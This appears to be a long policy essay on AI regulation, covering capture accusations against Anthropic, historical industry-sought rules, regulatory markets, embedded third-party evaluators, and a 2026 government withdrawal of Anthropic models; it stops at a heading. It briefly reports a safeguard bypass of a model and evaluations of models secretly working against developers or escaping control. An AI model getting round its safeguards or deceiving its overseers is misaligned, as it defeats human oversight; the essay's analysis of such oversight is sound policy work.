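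Models below the computing threshold may also become dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. As training becomes more efficient, small models may also acquire abilities that once required much larger ones. If Congress lowered the threshold to catch such models, Sacks's objection would regain much of its force. Leaving the threshold unchanged would spare small developers the cost but leave the public bearing more of the risk.

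The economist Sam Peltzman thinks that even regulation with health or safety benefits can reduce competition (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). He points to the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective, and to the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks left the market. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But complying with those rules costs far less than testing a drug, so his example mainly shows that cheap regulation leaves room for competition. The cost of testing a frontier model is likely to be closer to that of testing a drug.

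### What would prove capture

A law can benefit large companies even if they did not capture it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. By its standard, anyone who alleges capture needs an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry deliberately did enough to cause much of that shift.

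Carpenter and Moss think scholars have often claimed capture without fully demonstrating it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it grew older. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though writers have quoted it for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American case to a full demonstration, but they find the evidence of the airlines' intent and influence incomplete even there.

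Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, and Sacks's charge against Anthropic does not meet that standard. In March he conceded that the company might have ideological motives, but said its proposals were a form of capture "regardless", because they helped big companies (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that help would be at most an anticompetitive side effect.

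The evidence about Anthropic's intent is poor on both sides. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Albergotti, a technology journalist, thinks that Amodei and Clark sincerely believe their warnings. Hearsay and a journalist's judgement of character can't establish a company's motives. Nor is there yet a federal law whose effects anyone could measure, so the accusation of capture is still a prediction about what such a law would do.

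Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. Suppose a testing law prevents harm worth 100 and costs 40 to run. If industry influence wastes 30, the public is still 30 better off than with no law, but if it wastes 70, the public is 10 worse off. Someone who opposes a law because of capture therefore has to say how much of its benefit the industry would destroy.

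In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, from the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors. They call weakening regulation "corrosive capture."

### Four industries that asked

Since the forecast concerns what happens when companies ask for rules, earlier requests are a useful check on it.

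In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, told his industry's national association that each utility should have an exclusive territory, in exchange for public control of its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He wanted to escape competing networks, corrupt city councils that sold short franchises, and the threat of municipal ownership. His colleagues were unenthusiastic at first, but Wisconsin and New York created strong utility commissions in 1907 and most states eventually followed.

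Utilities gained protected markets and cheaper capital. Customers avoided paying for duplicate networks, and electricity prices fell for decades, though technology explains much of that. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland found no clear effect of regulation on electricity rates. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that states that regulated early had started with lower prices and profits than the others, and that prices and profits there rose after regulation. This fits Stigler's theory better than the idea that states stepped in to stop overcharging. The commissions also failed to control the holding companies that owned the utilities. Insull's collapsed in 1932, and its many small investors lost money.

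Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907, when independent companies operated about half of American telephones. He argued for a single national system and accepted public regulation in return, which he preferred to government ownership. Congress put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910. In 1913, facing an antitrust suit, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independents to its long-distance lines and stop buying competing telephone companies without approval.

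The independents gained access to the long-distance network, and AT&T avoided a break-up. In 1921 Congress let the commission exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and the commission approved nearly all of AT&T's purchases. By the 1930s AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. The concessions of 1913 had seemed to weaken the company, but the commission's later decisions mattered more.

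Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration for most of the 2000s. In 2009 Congress passed a bill that gave the agency powers over ingredients, marketing and new products but did not let it ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's leading brand, because limits on advertising and new products make it harder to win customers from the market leader.

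Philip Morris's internal documents provide unusually good evidence of why it sought federal tobacco regulation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied them in 2005 and found that the company hoped regulation would improve its reputation and its position in lawsuits. It held about half of the US cigarette market both before the 2009 law and ten years later, while total cigarette sales fell. Yet major public health groups had also campaigned for the law, which ended misleading labels such as "light". The law banned most flavoured cigarettes but spared menthol, which helped Lorillard, the maker of the leading menthol brand. Lorillard had opposed the law, so the companies that benefit from a rule are not always the ones that asked for it.

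In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's. Garrett Johnson and colleagues later found that after the EU law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. The kind of privacy law Zuckerberg wanted may therefore have favoured large companies.

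But Congress passed no general privacy law over the next five years, so Facebook gained little from its request except perhaps some goodwill. American regulators fined it $5 billion in July 2019 for breaking earlier privacy promises. In 2022 the European Union put its heaviest new duties on the largest platforms, including Facebook.

These four cases are famous partly because they make good stories about self-interest, so they can't show how often such requests lead to capture. They do show that the terms matter a great deal. Insull and Vail wanted protection from competitors, but no frontier developer has publicly asked for an exclusive territory. Philip Morris is a closer match for Amodei's proposals, because a safety agency's review of new products can protect those already on sale. AT&T's history shows a risk of relying on thresholds, since a regulator can undo a limit on large companies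 years after public attention has faded.

### How AI companies influence policy

Amodei answered the charge of capture in a post on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose policies that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53's revenue threshold and said the company had advocated stricter tests for frontier models than for others. His preferred form of pacing would limit only the best models and let challengers catch up. If Congress adopted it, the extra profit from a slower schedule would shrink as challengers' models improved.

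He overstates when he says SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold. Those that train models above its computing threshold have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But the law does roughly what he says, and his proposals are hard to reconcile with a plan to keep out small firms. Critics reply that the current exemption doesn't help a company that wants to reach the frontier later. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller expects the next breakthroughs to come from developers without such burdens and notes that Anthropic itself was once small.

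Research on AI lobbying suggests that weak rules are at least as great a worry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. These are expert opinions, not measurements of influence, but they describe something closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's industries closed to new competitors.

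Some of the companies' actions fit that description. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Amodei wrote in his August post that six months earlier, most of the industry still wanted to override all state regulation, with no apparent federal rules to replace it.

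Moss and Carpenter describe cultural capture, in which an industry influences officials even without lobbying because they adopt its view of the world and sincerely believe they are serving the public. AI regulators would be vulnerable to this because they depend on developers for technical knowledge and may hire from them. But relying on industry information does not prove capture. In a complex field, a regulator that has to learn from companies may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation.

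### When a self-interested request is right

A law can be good even if the company that asked for it expects to profit. In the two-developer game, a rule against racing leaves both developers better off, and the public too if racing is dangerous. The developers' gain is part of how the rule works, so that gain isn't evidence against the rule.

Carpenter and Moss's volume includes a similar case from early radio. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Historians later attributed the decision to the influence of existing stations, which benefited from it. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

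A proposal deserves more suspicion when one of its terms helps the company without making anyone safer. OpenAI's request that a federal law replace state laws on frontier risks therefore deserves more scrutiny than Amodei's call for tests, especially if the federal law is weaker. An antitrust exemption would also deserve scrutiny if it let developers discuss prices or customers. An exemption that covered only safety limits, under official supervision, would answer much of Sacks's objection about a cartel.

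The columnist Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can heed this warning by asking for a law and publishing its evidence, while letting others set the thresholds and exemptions.

Legislators can also make capture harder. Moss and Carpenter list safeguards that many agencies already use, including public comment on draft rules, court review and advice from independent experts. They also suggest assigning someone inside an agency to argue against its prevailing view. At an AI regulator, that person could start by asking small developers what each new rule would cost them.

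## The case for independent bodies between companies and officials

Some people distrust captured regulators as much as self-governing companies, and want neither company heads nor political officials to decide alone. They would let elected governments decide how much risk the public should bear, and have specialists outside the companies check whether a particular system stays within that limit.

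### Democratic and technical questions

Much of the theory comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who developed it for AI with Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two gaps in how governments approach AI. The first, the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a public demand for safety into requirements that engineers can test. Governments often respond by leaving the standards to industry, which creates the second gap, the democratic deficit, because private companies end up making choices about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for greater efficiency. Anthropic has an interest in how governments fill these gaps, but Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed.

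Suppose a legislature decides that a model may help with at most one in 1,000 attempts to misuse it for a serious cyberattack. Choosing that figure is a democratic question, because it trades security against usefulness and no experiment can settle it, but whether a model meets the limit is a technical one. If a tester makes 3,000 representative attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, since a model exactly at the limit would pass this test only 5% of the time.

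The example also shows that the two kinds of question overlap. Somebody has to choose 95% confidence over 99%, which would take about 4,600 attempts, and decide which attempts are representative. Both choices affect how much risk the public bears, and a legislature is unlikely to make either.

### Regulatory markets

In Hadfield and Clark's design, a government first sets the outcomes it requires. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve these outcomes, and audits those regulators afterwards. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

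A private regulator could write rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations, much as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invent better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. Competition is supposed to reward the regulators that achieve the required outcome with the least harm to innovation. A regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets would suit every circumstance.

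More recent proposals rely less on compulsion. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe independent verification organisations. These would compete for licences to check particular risks, such as biological weapons or self-harm. They would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete.

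Developers would have reasons to submit to verification even if no law required it. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing it showed otherwise. California's SB 813 also offered legal protection to companies that met private certifiers' standards, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and government departments could refuse to buy from unverified ones.

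### Ball's verifiers and Toner's agency

In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the policy writer Dean Ball applied Hadfield's division to two disputes about Fable 5, after the US government forced the model offline in June 2026. The first was about Anthropic secretly weakening some of the model's answers. Ball thought this was a suitable matter for politics because anyone could see it was unfair without running a test. The second was about the severity of the jailbreak, which required working out what attacks it made possible and how it compared with other jailbreaks. White House officials did this with little time or technical context, and they already disliked the company.

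Ball would give such judgements to private verification bodies under public oversight. He also wants Congress to pass a law that restrains the government as well as the industry. He admires the way the law constrains the Food and Drug Administration, though he does not propose an equivalent agency for AI. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in statute, and it must explain its refusal in writing and answer appeals.

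Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, would put more of the expertise inside government. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) that the United States needs a technically capable agency that can examine what companies are building, how they test it and how they manage the risks. She would add third-party audits and legal liability.

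Toner also wants to stop treating public release as the main checkpoint. Companies face strong commercial pressure to launch, so they and the government would tend to rush any test required before release. An unreleased model can also be misused by staff or stolen. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. The evaluator Apollo Research supports this with a recent example in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach because it arose much earlier in development.

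The nonprofit METR has already tried a voluntary version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. But the companies chose to take part and approved which non-public information METR could disclose, whereas an agency could require them to provide access and answer questions.

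Such an agency would take time to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. They want governments to start at once and spend almost without limit, but hold off on heavy regulation until they know more. Ball's plan would not avoid this problem entirely. A government that licenses verifiers needs enough expertise to tell good ones from bad, so his plan requires at least a small version of Toner's agency.

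### A safeguard that fails after release

The proposals would work differently if someone found a way around some of a model's cybersecurity safeguards a week after the developer released it.

In a regulatory market, the developer's private regulator would measure how much the flaw helped an attacker and compare the result with the government's limit. It could then order a repair, restrict some of the model's functions or impose a penalty. The government would step in if the regulator was too lenient. The regulator could act quickly because it would already know the model, but if it had approved the safeguards, it would have a reason to play down the flaw.

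Under Ball's approach, a verification body would judge how severe the flaw was. Officials would act on its findings within limits set by Congress, and would have to give reasons that the developer could challenge. This should make a narrow remedy more likely, such as switching off the affected functions instead of withdrawing the whole model. Giving reasons and hearing appeals takes time, so the law would probably need a temporary emergency power that lapsed unless the verification body confirmed the danger.

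Toner's agency would probably have examined the model before its release and might have found the flaw then. If it hadn't, quarterly assessments alone would help little. If a flaw appeared at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the next assessment would be 45 days away on average, so the agency would also need prompt incident reports and the power to act on them. Liability would give the developer a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

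All of these approaches depend on somebody deciding in advance how much failure to tolerate. Developers cannot make every safeguard perfect, and a rule that treated any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a model would keep most useful models off the market.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No American verifier has a government licence to judge frontier models yet, but outside evaluators have begun to work inside two developers. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had desks and equipment at Anthropic and nearly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

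In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) details the terms on which Anthropic gave six people at METR, a third-party evaluator, internal access similar to that of employees. The team works separately from the rest of METR and does not normally see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can tell the public how much access it received.

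Anthropic previously had more control. METR wrote its October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, although the review was critical. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

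Redactions mattered more in November, when the nonprofit METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how the redactions affected them. The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. The right to publish therefore has some value, although readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

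Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too, but the pilot programme the company announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
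|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot freely publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
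| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask for a delay or request redactions of confidential information, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

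Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

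None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run, internal use or a release. Evaluators have some of the information that officials lacked in June, but they don't have the authority that officials used. If an evaluator found something alarming, it could tell the company and, within the limits on publication, warn the public, but the company would still decide what to do.

### Who pays and who chooses

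The most familiar objection is that verifiers will be lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities. American regulators had officially recognised a few agencies and written their ratings into financial rules, so many investors had to rely on them. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and that 83% of those given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

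Competition can make this worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained share in the corporate bond market, its two larger rivals issued higher ratings that predicted defaults less accurately. In a regulatory market, officially recognized bodies would likewise be paid by the companies they review and compete for their business.

Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on the government to check private regulators against actual outcomes. This should work well for card fraud, which happens every day. It would work much less well for AI catastrophes. A lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records until the first disaster, just as ratings of mortgage-backed securities looked sound while house prices were rising.

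The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if it is credible. Suppose a lenient verdict keeps a contract worth $20 million, and losing the licence would cost the verifier $100 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above one in five. There are only a handful of American frontier developers, so each client would provide a large part of a verifier's income. The government might also hesitate to close one of only two or three qualified verifiers.

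Today's evaluators mostly avoid direct payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either. However, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

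An evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November counts somewhat against this criticism, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) notes, so they may not invite a harsh one back.

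Paying verifiers in a way that doesn't depend on their verdicts would address much of this. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet. Good evidence for the approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

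Smoke is easier to measure than deception in an AI system, but the incentives are similar. Random assignment would also change Hadfield's market a great deal, because verifiers would no longer compete to please developers and would have less reason to keep costs low. They could still compete for licences by showing the government that they find faults others miss.

Evaluators would also be more independent if companies could not easily dismiss them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) takes the Federal Reserve as a model. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, presidents can remove them only for cause, and the bank does not rely on Congress for its budget. Caputo wanted similar protection for the safety teams inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators could be protected too, with fixed terms that a company could not cut short because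 of an unwelcome report.

### Standards and legal force

Good incentives will not help if verifiers do not know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly check. A certificate might inspire more confidence than the evidence deserves. This objection applies more strongly to certifying that a model is aligned than to testing whether a known jailbreak works. The lack of settled methods also makes redactions more harmful, since researchers need to see evidence to develop better standards.

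Verification without legal force may delay a law. Hadfield and Freedman worry that voluntary self-regulation can look like accountability and so weaken support for binding rules. They think private oversight works best when the state backs it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Private fire safety codes gain legal force when public authorities adopt them.

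Their remedies are licensing, mandatory minimum standards and liability rules that attach consequences to a verifier's findings. The Ohio bill would attach a consequence, but if any licensed verifier's approval earns protection in court, a developer has good reason to choose the most lenient one. A legislature could remove that choice by assigning verifiers, and it could deny the protection to developers that conceal evidence. For the most serious dangers, a verifier's findings would need to reach an agency with the power to block a model, as they would under Amodei's proposed law.

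Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The proposal would be much more valuable if it prevented developers, including Anthropic, from choosing and dismissing their own evaluators.

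## What the US government did in 2026, when asked and unasked

Licensed verifiers, a new federal agency and a law like Amodei's would all depend on officials using their powers sensibly. American officials' actions in 2026 give some evidence of how they might use such powers. In June, without being asked, they forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. In September, when developers asked for binding limits, the White House offered a voluntary pact.

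### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text and, as Fortune reported, did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials had already argued for weeks about how restrictive the testing should be and whether to make it mandatory. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version without a ceremony.

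The testing programme in Executive Order 14409 covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and may help officials choose those partners. Agencies had until August 1 to set this up. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

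The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define the models it covered, relied on existing budgets and left it unclear which agency should do some of the technical work. If a major developer declined to take part, its models would escape review.

OpenAI also disagreed with the choice of tester. Its own plan, published the same day, proposed CAISI, a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA knows far more about hacking, but it works in secret, so outsiders would struggle to check its judgements. No one had orders to test for the other three dangers on Amodei's list.

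### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, before the voluntary programme existed. Officials were already uneasy about Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

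On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Jassy also said that every developer's frontier models worried him. Accounts differ on how the conversation came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and White House officials then sent him to Bessent. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback (Cai and Haslett 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

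The next morning Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other senior officials. A White House official said officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". In several tense calls, officials urged Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He replied that the flaw was specific and far less serious than one that would defeat all the safeguards.

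The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that one official later called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier sign that the government saw the export of Fable as a security threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at Trump's direction, then sent a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter would have this effect, Lutnick told him that was the goal,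 according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### What officials knew and what they explained

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow flaw. The company believed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what Amazon's report showed Fable doing. It later ran tests and found that several weaker models could. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but independent security experts made the same point in an open letter to the administration.

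Officials may also have acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. That suspicion would explain why the controls covered Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations had. A gap in Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to take Mythos away from organisations that used it to find flaws in their own software.

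On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, and who could restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the export-control statute requires before the department adds an emerging technology to its list.

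Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this type of letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

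Officials can be right to act on thin evidence. Suppose withdrawing a model for three weeks costs $1 billion and a major cyberattack would cost $200 billion. The withdrawal is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than half a percentage point. But an attacker who can get the same help from GPT-5.5 loses almost nothing when Fable is withdrawn, so the reduction could be close to zero even if the flaw was real. The comparison with other models that the House members requested would therefore be the best evidence of whether the decision was sound.

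### What Anthropic agreed to

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate and asked for more. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after the heads of several agencies approved the changes, and Fable returned the next day.

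Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new safeguard stopped more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's specialists had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than its political leaders did.

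Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in return for promises from Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also said in its own post that when a model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will tell the government about serious failures of those safeguards and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter left open the possibility of new controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the technology site Noqta (2026).

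Most of these promises would be sensible terms in a law for every frontier developer. But officials obtained them from one company while its main products were offline, so the promises did not bind its competitors. Anthropic itself asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. On June 12 it had complained that the withdrawal did not follow the transparent statutory process it wanted.

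### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to Altman the day before because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

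OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. About 20 partners had access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack, and the government approved them one by one. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but did not want it to become "the long-term default", as The Next Web (2026) reported. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9.

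News reports described this as government approval, which the White House denied. An official told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was formally correct under section 3(c), but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models in one evening. Kessler also told the House that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary pathway. Weeks earlier, Dean Ball had concluded in Hyperdimensional that every frontier developer in practice needed explicit approval.

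Even so, officials handled GPT-5.6 much better than Fable. They raised their concerns before the launch, so no customer lost a product they relied on. CAISI's tests and the limited preview were over in 13 days. Officials may have learned from the earlier episode. OpenAI had also kept them informed about the model since before Anthropic withdrew Fable, and it had a better relationship with the administration than Anthropic did after its dispute over military use. If the process works well mainly for companies on good terms with the White House, developers can't rely on it.

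The administration could have solved part of this problem by publishing its criteria. On August 4, the largest developers agreed at the White House to the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for. But Fortune (2026) reported that the government did not plan to release the document, including its thresholds and the models it covered. Smaller developers were understandably unhappy, since they couldn't prepare for thresholds they weren't allowed to see.

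### The White House accord

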